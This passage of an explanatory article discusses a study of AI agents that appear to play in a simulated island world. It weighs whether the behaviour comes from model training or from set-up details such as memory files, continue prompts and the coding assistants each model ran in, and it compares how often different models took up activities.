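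On the other reading, the objective came from the model's training and the rest of the set-up. The project's web page, *Is this Machine Playing?*, describes the agent as having "a curious disposition and no goal", but the disposition guides the agent's behaviour much as a goal would. Removing the file did not remove everything that encouraged exploration. The agents still had a memory file with instructions to record techniques, label hypotheses and note what would confirm or refute them, which is close to an instruction to experiment. If nothing else changed, they would also have kept receiving the message to continue. Without that message, much of the activity would have stopped, because the model often ended its turn and waited for a person to reply.

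The differences between models also suggest that training matters. Cloos and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 5, rate ten hours of behaviour for the four signs of play. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, with Sonnet 4.5 in between. The ratings add up over episodes, so an agent can score higher by doing more as well as by playing better. They also rely on a model to recognise play, just as OMNI relies on one to recognise what is interesting.

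Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 had the same curiosity file as the Opus agents but took up far fewer activities. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported laying a pattern. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or editing their files. Each model ran inside its own company's coding assistant, so the software may explain part of the gap.

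Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents were not just replaying examples from their training data, because they learned facts about a world that did not exist when the model was trained. This argument is convincing for the facts but less so for the choice of activities, since people write about constellations, bowling and memorials. An agent can learn something new about throwing even if its reasons for throwing come from human text.

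The two readings are partly compatible. Nobody wrote an objective for the island, but people wrote the text the model learned from, and its developers chose the rewards that later shaped it. Cloos and colleagues do not claim to know which part of this process produced the behaviour. Comparing the model before and after assistant training, with blank memory files, would test this more directly than removing one file.
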